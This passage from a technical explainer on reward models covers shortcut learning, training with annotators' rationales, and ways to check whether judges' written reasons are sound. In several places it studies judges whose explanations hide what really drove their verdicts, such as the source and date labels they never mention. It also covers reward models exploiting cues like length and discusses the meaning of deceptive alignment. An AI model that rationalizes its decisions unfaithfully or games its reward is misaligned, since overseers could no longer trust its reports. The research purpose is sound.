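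Further training on these pairs reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for agreement.

The team attributes these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did. Under the formula above, a developer can overcorrect for length by adding too many pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. If these outnumber the pairs in which it is longer by 360 to 90, the weight on length becomes −0.7 and the reward model starts to penalise long answers. Developers therefore need to know both which feature to change and how much people value it.

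Identifying a shortcut may not be enough to fix it either. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. But when they left out passive sentences whose hypotheses followed from them, BERT scored 0% on those sentences. The added data still contained many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, and BERT had apparently learned to reject the hypothesis whenever the sentence was passive.

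### Finding shortcuts nobody has named

Automatically discovering which features predict preference labels can suggest which ones to correct for. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 percentage points, often because voters preferred an answer with toxic content. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and did about as well as before on other skills.

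A person still had to read the examples and decide that this preference was harmful, because the method also found harmless ones, such as a preference for lists. The method extracts features from numerical summaries of text, which Movva and colleagues think are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. It would therefore probably miss a shortcut such as preferring a false but plausible explanation.

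Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with labels that people had checked, found the pairs it got wrong and collected more pairs like them. This can correct a shortcut that nobody has described, if the checked data includes cases where the shortcut fails. But if the people checking those cases fall for the same cue, their labels will match the reward model's choices and the comparison will miss the mistakes.

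## Training reward models on stated reasons

Ana's and Ben's labels have the same effect on the standard loss because it doesn't include their reasons. Developers can bring reasons into training by using a rationale to alter the training data, to penalise reliance on the wrong feature, or to give the model something extra to predict or read. These methods generally assume that the rationale is sound, so a false one could do harm even when the label is correct.

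### Highlights and penalties

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) described an early method in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They trained a classifier to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted about nine phrases in each that supported the correct verdict. They then made copies of each review, each missing one highlighted phrase, and trained the classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original.

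With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. In a separate timing test, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of four annotators. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters similarly highlight what they like and dislike in two AI responses and give reasons before choosing between them.

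In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalized a model for relying on parts of an input that annotations marked as irrelevant. They measured how strongly each marked part affected the model's prediction and added the square of that effect to the loss. In one experiment, images of handwritten digits had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit during training but was random during testing. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty and roughly 96% with it, matching what the same network reached on images without patches.

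Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found much smaller benefits from penalties in their comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*. They trained models to recognise clothing in images with misleading patches, backgrounds or colour casts. Methods that acted on the models' explanations moved those explanations up to 14 percentage points closer to the correct region on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut stopped working. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A model's explanations can therefore come to resemble human reasons while its decisions barely change.

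Cutting out the background worked less well against a colour cast, which covers the clothing too. Length poses a similar problem because developers can't remove it without changing the rest of the answer, but they can write new pairs instead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* takes its reasons from a language model rather than from the raters. The model lists the qualities that matter and produces versions of an answer that differ in one of them. Together with the tied pairs described earlier, this improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

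### How ReCouPLe splits the reward

Hwang and colleagues, whose cube experiments showed reward models relying on colour, developed a method called ReCouPLe to make a reward model use the stated reason. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description and the rationale into lists of numbers, or vectors. Call them t and s.
2. A trainable encoder turns each of the robot's attempts into a vector e. The reward is the dot product e·t, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.
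3. The method splits e into a part that points along s and a part at right angles to s. This also splits the reward in two:

r_reason = (e·s)(s·t) / (s·s)

r_rest = e·t − r_reason

For example, let s = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8). If the preferred attempt has e = (2, 1), its reward is 2.0, with 1.2 from the stated reason and 0.8 from the rest. If the rejected attempt has e = (0, 1), its reward is 0.8, all from the rest. The stated reason then accounts for the whole difference of 1.2 between the two rewards, which is the goal of training.

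Let Δ_reason and Δ_rest be the differences in each part of the reward, chosen minus rejected. The loss has three terms:

- **L_reason = −log σ(Δ_reason).** This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied only to the part along the reason, so that this part has to predict the label.
- **L_equal = (Δ_rest)².** This penalises any difference between the two attempts in the rest of the reward.
- **L_ratio = max(0, |r_reason| / (|r_reason| + |r_rest|) − α).** This applies when the reason accounts for more than a share α of an attempt's reward, and stops the encoder from putting everything along s.

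The total loss is L_reason plus a weighted sum of the other two losses. A looser version replaces L_equal with −log σ(Δ_reason − Δ_rest), which only encourages the reason to matter more than everything else. It also adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward.

The encoder has to learn what "larger" looks like, because these formulas don't specify it. It could in principle represent redness along the vector for "the cube is larger". Sharing a reason across tasks makes this mistake harder. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so an encoder that relied on colour would need opposite rules for the two tasks.

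### Results after the colours were swapped

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 pairs per task and tested them with the colours swapped. These are the results for reward models that received numerical data about the scene:

| Training | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Labels only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| ReCouPLe with L_equal | 82.0% | 94.0% |
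| ReCouPLe with L_equal, reasons on a quarter of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

The rise from 54% to 82% on picking slightly overstates the effect of the reasons, because the model that scored 54% was trained on only one task. With both tasks, the reasons added 22 points. Naming the right feature did little without L_equal, the loss term that discourages the model from using other features. Removing that term cut average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% achieved with labels alone.

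Training with reasons for half of the pairs gave 76.7% on picking, slightly less than with reasons for a quarter. The results are averages of three training runs, so a difference this small may be chance. More data helped ReCouPLe considerably. With 2,000 pairs per task, it reached 91.3% on picking, while labels alone reached 69.3%.

The benefit was smaller with four tasks. ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking was 77.3%, against 70.7% for labels alone, but it did worse than labels alone on pulling (86.0% against 90.7%). But when the reward models took images as input instead of numerical data, ReCouPLe scored at least 96% on all four tasks, while labels alone scored between 53.3% and 86.7%.

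L_equal suits pairs that differ in only one relevant way. Hwang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the reasons varied from pair to pair, such as moving a puck closer to a goal or gripping it more firmly. On two tasks with a misleading background colour, the looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0%, L_equal scored 71.3% and 76.0%, and training on labels alone scored 36.7% and 22.7%. The looser version may suit AI responses better because they usually differ in several relevant ways, but the experiments covered only simulated robots.

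### Reasons as something to predict or read

A simpler approach is to have the reward model predict the reason as well as the label. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated robots' routes. In each one, the annotator chose a route and selected reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had one output for the reward and another for the reasons, both computed from the same internal features.

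Policies trained on both this learned reward and the ordinary task reward reached their goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for policies trained on the task reward alone. This comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, because the learned reward also drew on the preferences. Training a model to predict a reason also doesn't force its reward to depend on that reason. When Hwang and colleagues added a loss term of this general kind on the cube tasks, accuracy on picking after the swap was 62%, only two percentage points higher than with labels alone.

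A reward model can also take a rationale as input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models write a critique of each response, then gave a scalar reward model both the response and its critique to score. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, one reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 71.8% to 85.3%. A different reward model, which started from a more fully trained language model, scored 90.3% without critiques but only 74.5% with critiques from a small, weak model.

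That drop shows that poor explanations can be worse than none, even when the preference labels are the same. The reward model also read weak critiques during the test, so the result doesn't show whether the damage happened in training. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also lowered the score slightly, to 87.1%, so the method itself may have been part of the problem.

### PREDILECT

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) used raters' written reasons to find the moments that mattered in a robot's behaviour. A rater chose between two videos and could explain the choice in writing. GPT-4 then matched the explanation to a short list of features, such as speed or distance from people, and noted whether the rater approved and whether the value was high or low. A program found the stretch of the preferred video where that feature was highest or lowest. Extra terms in the loss were meant to raise the reward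 for stretches the rater liked and lower it for those they disliked.

This lets a rater criticise the video they prefer. Someone might prefer the second video but complain that the robot in it came too close to a group of people, and a preference label cannot record that complaint.

In two simulated tasks, PREDILECT learned faster with 200 comparisons than standard training did with 400. A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, with errors in 10% of the preferences but none added to the reasons. Holk and colleagues also ran a study with two groups of 20 people, in which each person judged 20 pairs. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on preferences alone.

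Participants explained 61% of the preferences they gave. Judged against a human reader, GPT-4 correctly identified the features in these explanations 86% of the time, but participants had not mentioned 11.5% of the features it reported. Many of its errors still fitted the robot's general goal, which was part of GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 can therefore misreport a sound explanation before it reaches the reward model.

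### Training a policy to explain preferences

Developers who use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can train the policy on rationales directly. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added one term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − γ log π(rationale | prompt, chosen response, rejected response)

Here π is the probability the policy gives to the rationale when asked why the chosen response is better, and γ sets how much this counts. The policy therefore learns to explain each preference as well as to favour the chosen response. Language models wrote the rationales, and in the main experiments the team used the same 7-billion-parameter model that it was training.

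On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model in around 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. DPO with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs, and its win rate eventually passed 66%. Accuracy on trivia questions was also slightly higher with rationales, at 35.7% against 34.9%.

The rationales also shortened the policy's outputs, which had an average length on this dataset of 364 with rationales and 2,021 without. Just and colleagues noticed that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. That could be an improvement, but it also suggests that a policy can learn whatever quality the rationales praise, whether or not it was the reason for the original preference.

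### Correct labels with false reasons

Suppose a rater correctly prefers the robot that picks up the larger cube, but writes "because the cube is red". A simplified reward model shows what could happen. Let its reward be w_size × size + w_red × redness, where size is 1 for the larger cube and redness is 1 for the red cube, and both are otherwise 0. Both weights start at zero, and the larger cube is red in every training pair. Applying L_reason and L_equal directly to these two features gives:

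| Training signal | Weight on size | Weight on redness | Larger blue cube against smaller red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Grows | Grows equally | Tie |
| Label and "the cube is larger" | Grows | Stays at 0 | Larger cube wins |
| Label and "the cube is red" | Stays at 0 | Grows | Smaller cube wins |

Every label is correct in all three cases. Labels alone don't determine whether the reward model learns to use size or colour. Adding the false reason directly trains the reward model to use colour, and L_equal penalises any use of size.

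A few false reasons would do less damage. If L_equal has a weight of 1 and 90% of the reasons are true, the reward model's weights settle at 1.11 for size and 0.03 for redness. If only 60% are true, they settle at 0.32 and 0.15. The larger cube still scores higher, but by much less, and it scores lower if fewer than 50% of the reasons are true. False reasons could easily be in the majority if most raters rely on the same shortcut.

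In ReCouPLe itself, the outcome would depend on what the encoder had learned "red" to mean. If raters wrote "the cube is red" for picking and "the cube is blue" for placing, the tasks would no longer share a reason, and the encoder might learn size or colour for either one. If other pairs had already tied "red" to the colour red, the false reason would push the reward towards colour, much as it does in the simplified model.

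A program wrote all the rationales that Hwang and colleagues used, and all were true, so they did not test the effect of false ones. They acknowledge that real rationales may be unreliable. They also tried 16 wordings, some of which mentioned colour, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%, so an irrelevant detail in a true reason seems to do little harm.

An experiment by Ross and colleagues closely resembles the cube example. They made small images that a network could classify equally well by comparing the corner pixels or by comparing three pixels at the top. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. When annotations marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule from the same labels. Fifty annotated images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if every training batch included some of them. Both rules were valid in this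 experiment, but the same kind of annotation could presumably steer a network towards a bad rule.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), classifiers trained only on labels needed large datasets before they made similar predictions, while those also trained on reasons always agreed closely. Models trained on the same false reason might agree just as closely and all be wrong, so consistent results would not expose the mistake.

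Just and colleagues tested bad rationales more directly. They kept the preference pairs but shuffled the rationales among them, so that none matched its pair. The resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original rationales. When they reversed the meaning of the rationales instead, the policy won 10% and lost 87%.

These results show that the content of a rationale matters, but not whether bad rationales are worse than none, because the team did not compare either policy with ordinary DPO. Reversed rationales also contradict the label, whereas a false reason such as "because the cube is red" supports it. The team's mathematical analysis records only which response a rationale supports, so it treats a true reason and a false one as equally informative if both support the winner.

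Two studies of text classification also suggest that bad rationales reduce the benefit. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports that models trained to write shuffled explanations relied more on shortcuts than models trained on matching ones. In *What to Learn, and How* (2021), a model that used only the words people had highlighted misclassified 26% of examples in one dataset, and it would have classified about a quarter of those correctly from the full text. Leaving out relevant words did more harm than including irrelevant ones, so many of these highlights may have been incomplete rather than false.

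None of these studies trained a scalar reward model on correct labels with false human reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues list training on deliberately bad rationales as future work. The cube tasks would be a convenient place to start, since researchers could replace a growing share of the true reasons with "the cube is red" and repeat the colour swap.

A rationale can be useful to these methods without being honest. If Ben writes "A is more accurate" without having checked, he still directs training towards accuracy, whereas the honest reason, "A is longer", would direct it towards length. But Ben would also call a long answer more accurate when it was wrong, so a reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of accuracy. If he admits that he judged by length, a developer can at least discard the reason and check the label.

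## Measuring how often a reward model's written reason is wrong

Three papers from 2026 check generative reward models' rationales in bulk by comparing each one with a reference. All three use pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose raters had to explain their choices. The papers define a match differently, which changes the results considerably.

### Recovering the raters' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues define rationale consistency as the average share of human reasons that a model also gives. To measure it, they built HelpSteer3-Atomic, which has 1,000 response pairs divided equally among coding, general, multilingual and scientific prompts. GPT-5 split the raters' comments into separate points, each about a specific problem with a response. It left out vague remarks and points on which the raters contradicted each other. The team kept pairs with three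 to seven points, averaging 4.4 per pair.

The model being tested lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then gives its verdict. A second language model scores how fully each of these reasons covers each human one, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one match, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several human reasons. Let S be the highest total score that any set of matches gives for a pair, and H the number of human reasons. Over N pairs:

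Rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S / H)

In the earlier example of the advertisements for Tips, the expert preferred Response B and made four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements.
- Response A goes over the limit of 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 made every point except the one about hashtags, so it scored 3/4 = 0.75. o3-mini chose the same response but made none of the four points, so it scored 0.

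The expert's fourth point criticizes B, the winner, so it is no reason to prefer B, but o3 still earned credit for mentioning it. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a model raises the same points people did, which is not quite the same as whether its reasons support its verdict. The third point is also debatable, because three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags count, and the user had written only "count limit 100".

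Across 19 models, the best scores were only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their label accuracy was similar, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Model rankings were similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. The choice of grader made little difference, since scores from a weaker and a stronger grader were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). But both graders used the same human lists, so their agreement does not show that the lists were right.

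A model's score drops when it misses reasons that humans gave, and the score includes pairs on which the model's verdict was wrong, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the model's reasons are wrong. Each list of human reasons also pools the comments of several raters, so one careful person might score well below 1. In the language inference studies, people who agreed on a label often gave different types of reason. Researchers would need to score individual raters to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

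### Correct verdicts that miss the main reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure something closer to being right for the wrong reason. They call it spurious correctness:

Spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check / all correct verdicts

Gemini 3 Pro acts as the meta-judge. It identifies the deciding factors in a reference rationale, checks whether the reward model's rationale names them, and gives a pass or fail. In one example, a user says their presentation went terribly. The reference rationale favors Response A because it is sympathetic, while Response B is clinical. A reward model that prefers A for its bulleted list reaches the right verdict but fails the check.

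These are some of the results on HelpSteer3 data:

| Model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right verdict and rationale passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
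| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose one, would rank about equal on an ordinary accuracy test. For every 1,000 pairs, RRM-32B would give 747 correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B would give 741, but only about 306 of RRM-32B's and 445 of Qwen3-14B's would come with a rationale that passed. The gap was similar on two other datasets, at 36.7% against 20.1% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% against 36.9% on PPE-Preference.

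Lai and colleagues found that stronger models generally had lower rates of spurious correctness, and that reasoning at length before answering usually reduced the rate. It cut GPT-5's rate from 20.5% to 11.7%, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 29.5%.

The meta-judge is instructed to fail rationales that invent a problem, are too vague, or focus on a different factor from the reference. In the Everest example, a judge that wrote only "A is more accurate" would probably fail, and so would one that objected only to B's missing explanation. The rate of 59.0% therefore includes false reasons, incomplete ones, and possibly some good ones missing from the reference.

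### Counting only decisive arguments

The third measure, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compares a model's critique directly with the raters' critiques. Wang and colleagues count only key arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the raters found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, they count only that error among the human arguments.

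Let G be the number of key arguments in the model's critique, R the number in the human one, and M the number that match. Precision is M/G and recall is M/R. The similarity score combines them:

F1 = 2M / (G + R)

A critique counts as sound if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the raters' only key argument is that "100 °C" is wrong. A model that makes this argument alone scores 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If it adds one other key argument, it scores 0.67, and if it adds two, it scores exactly 0.5 and fails, even though it found the decisive error and its other arguments may be valid. Using recall alone would avoid this, but when the team rewarded recall in training, models learned to write far too many criticisms.

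The team tested graders on 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human mark on 45 of them when it was given the human critique for comparison, and on 36 without it. GPT-4o-mini matched on 36 with the human critique and 13 without it. The human critique clearly helped these graders, but 49 cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

On HelpSteer3 pairs, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the reward model wrote that both answers were factually correct and preferred A for its structure, but the human critique identified historical inaccuracies in B.

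### Two error rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rate of 26.1% by this measure and 12.4% by spurious correctness. Both rates are shares of correct verdicts, so mismatched denominators don't explain the gap. The published figures confirm the denominator for spurious correctness, since 78.4% × (1 − 0.124) = 68.7%, which matches, within rounding, the reported share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a passing rationale.

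Several other things differ:

| | Critique similarity | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate | 26.1% | 12.4% |
| Denominator | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts |
| Reference | Raters' critiques | Gemini 3 Pro's summary of raters' comments |
| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| To pass | F1 above 0.5 on key arguments | Names the deciding factors in the reference |
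| Gemini 2.5 Pro's label accuracy | 82.1% | 78.4% |

The difference in label accuracy suggests that the prompts or the selection of pairs also varied. Extra arguments lower the F1 score but do not count against a rationale in the other test, which may explain part of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leniency towards its own work does not explain it, because the model graded its own critiques in the study where it did worse. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so neither figure reliably estimates how often the model's reasons are wrong. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable.

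### Who writes the reference

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references used to measure spurious correctness and graded the rationales. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model on all three datasets. Its result on PPE-Preference is particularly suspicious because it predicted the preferred response only 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B (65.2%), yet 98.4% of its correct verdicts passed the check. It may have passed so often because it explains a given verdict in much the same way each time, whether or not the explanation is right.

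Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's grading with human grading on 53 rationales by Qwen3-14B and found close agreement (an F1 of 0.90). The human graders used the same references as Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison did not test whether the references were correct. It also did not test how Gemini 3 Pro graded its own rationales.

This problem probably affects Gemini 3 Pro's own figure most. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slightly lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the meta-judge did not simply favour Google's models. Favouritism also does not easily explain the 19-point gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, since neither is a Gemini model.

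The references for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have a further weakness. The datasets have labels but no human reasons, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, they told it to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. When a label is wrong, this produces a plausible defence of the wrong answer. In Wu's experiment with false feedback, DeepSeek-V3 similarly praised a response it had rejected.

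For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro worked from three raters' comments, with instructions to treat their findings as true, side with the majority, and give objective errors more weight than matters of taste. A mistake the raters shared would therefore enter the reference. If Ben wrote that A was longer and another rater wrote that B's figure was wrong, the reference would probably keep only the second reason. HelpSteer3-Atomic also leaves out vague comments. Both sets of references are tidier than the raters' actual reasons, so neither can show how often people were right for the wrong reason.

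Tidying can also remove a good reason. In one HelpSteer3-Atomic pair, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and Response A assumes that the user means Geoffrey Howe. One rater pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as irrelevant when compiling the list. When GPT-5 later judged the pair, it criticised A for switching to Howe instead of considering Douglas Hurd. This criticism was sensible but matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% because it had also made all three listed points. Under the F1 measure, the unlisted point could have lowered its score.

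Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid justifications, but they think this matters little in practice because advanced models from different developers mostly agree with the references. This agreement is some evidence that good judges converge on the same reasons, but models can also share errors, which agreement would not reveal.

### Errors planted in advance

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful references by choosing the flaw first. GPT-4o expanded a known correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the seven judges tested, then checked whether the rationale for each correct verdict identified the relevant problem.

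On a set of 245 difficult pairs, the results for correct verdicts varied widely:

| Judge | Rationales that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 75–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 57–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 50–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 25–100% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 33–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.2% | 23–77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 11–78% |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these judges. The percentages also seem to come from small counts (85.7% is 6 out of 7, and 91.7% is 11 out of 12), so the team may have graded only a few rationales for each judge. Li and colleagues describe this part of their results as exploratory.

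A human annotator agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91.7% of 120 rationales. In every disagreement, the annotator accepted a rationale that the model had rejected, usually one about a missing qualification. The true pass rates may therefore be somewhat higher. However, the annotator could see the model's decisions, which may have increased agreement.

Checking rationales only when the verdict is correct can make an inaccurate judge look good. Three quarters of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts came with a supporting rationale, but its verdicts were wrong so often that Li and colleagues estimate it got both the verdict and the rationale right on only 20.3% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spurious correctness has the same limitation, since a judge could score well by reaching correct verdicts only on pairs where the reason is obvious.

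When researchers plant an error in one response of a pair, they know what the rationale should mention, but the pair is simpler than most real ones. Two ordinary responses may differ in accuracy, tone and completeness at once, and people can disagree about which difference matters most.

All the general-purpose models in these comparisons were released in 2025 or earlier. Stronger models tended to give better reasons, so models released in 2026 may well do better, but these results cannot show by how much.

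### Checking a rationale without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that matching a reference does not prove that a rationale is valid. A good rationale can differ from the reference, and a bad one can resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim and the conclusions follow.
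- **Coverage:** how many of the important differences between the responses the rationale addresses. A language model lists up to six of these, without seeing the rationale or its verdict.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

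Decision support depends on fixed weights. For scientific questions, these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale establishes only that Response A gives the right boiling point and B does not. The method considers the worst case for A, in which B is better in every other respect:

0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

It then rescales this from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which gives (1 − 0.20)/2 = 0.40. If the rationale also showed that A was at least as good in every other respect, the worst case would be 0.40 and the score 0.70. Most people would consider the wrong boiling point enough on its own, so the fixed weights seem too strict when one error is decisive.

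Language models do most of the checking, so their mistakes can affect the score, as can a mistaken reference. In the test on 49 critiques, graders did much worse without a human reference, but they had to make one overall judgment, whereas DeCert breaks the task into smaller checks. Some outside evidence supports the method. A judge trained with it, using no human reasons, improved from 0.206 to 0.262 on HelpSteer3-Atomic. These scores also depend on how high the judge ranks its matching reasons, so they are not comparable with the 0.4 reported for the best models.

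Sun and colleagues also sorted the reasons by type of flaw. Before the judge was trained on rationale quality, it claimed that a response was more correct without giving evidence in 35.0% of its reasons, and it reached a conclusion that did not follow in 21.5%. This breakdown is more informative than a single failure rate because it separates a judge that asserts accuracy without checking from one whose argument makes no sense.

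### Whether the rationale led to the verdict

All of these methods grade the reason a model wrote, which may not be why it reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* calls this problem rationalization bias, where a judge regularly gives persuasive explanations that cite features with no effect on its decision. Such a judge could repeat every human reason and score 1 for rationale consistency.

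One test is to change something that should not matter. In the experiments described in *The Silent Judge* (2025), each response carried a label with its supposed source (a human, a language model or unknown) or its supposed date (2025 or 1950). The researchers swapped the labels and calculated two rates:

- **Verdict shift rate:** the share of verdicts that changed after the swap.
- **Cue acknowledgment rate:** the share of explanations that gave the label as a reason.

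The judges favoured responses labelled as new over those labelled as old. They also favoured responses labelled as human over those labelled as coming from a language model, and preferred both to responses labelled as being of unknown origin. Their explanations never mentioned the labels. This is much stronger evidence of a hidden influence than a poor match with a reference, because the text of the responses stayed the same.

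*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two rates, with 100 comparisons for each dataset and type of label. If the labels don't affect a judge's verdicts, its explanations don't need to mention them, so a low acknowledgment rate is a fault only if the verdicts shift.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard called cue invariance, which requires the verdict and the general character of the explanation to stay the same when the label changes. A judge that meets this standard for one cue may still rely on another, such as length.

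Sun and colleagues ran the opposite test. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed too. Before training on rationale quality, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment 64.5% of the time and repeated a claim that was no longer true 34.0% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 87.2% and 30.5%. Repeating an outdated claim is a clear failure. An updated assessment shows that the rationale responds to the text, but not that the verdict depended on the rationale, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot establish that dependence.

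The same uncertainty makes the term "deceptive alignment" misleading when *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses it for correct verdicts with incorrect reasons. The paper cites 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues, where the term refers to a model that has its own goal and behaves well during training so that its developers will not change that goal. o3-mini gave poor reasons for a correct choice, but nothing in the test suggests that it had a hidden goal or was trying to mislead anyone.

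## Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

Checks like these can help train a judge as well as test one. A generative reward model is a language model, so developers can train it by reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. Three papers from 2026 make the reward depend on the rationale too.

### Why a two-way verdict is a weak reward

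A judge that picks between two responses at random earns the full reward half the time. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, developers usually avoid this problem in mathematics training by removing true-or-false and multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as fill-in-the-blank questions. They can't do the same with preference pairs, because choosing between two responses is the task.

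A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can do better than guessing by using a shortcut. Suppose checking the facts gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and picking the longer response gives it 70% of the time. If each right verdict earns a reward of 1, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, so checking gains only 0.1. Now suppose the reward also requires a sound reason, which the judge can give for three quarters of the right verdicts it reaches by checking, but for none it reaches by picking the longer response. The average rewards fall to 0.6 for checking and 0 for picking the longer response.

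Two of the three papers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a judge. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and the algorithm makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict and every judgment gets the verdict right, they all earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the pair, even if some of the reasons are much better than others.

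### Three rewards for a reason

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the verdict's reward (1 or 0) by a score for the rationale. The method matches the judge's reasons with human ones, as rationale consistency does, but the judge must list its reasons in order of importance. For each reason that matches, the method calculates the share of matching reasons in the judge's list up to and including that one. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons.

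In the earlier example of the advertisements for Tips, the expert made four points. If a judge's first, second and fourth reasons match, its score is:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69

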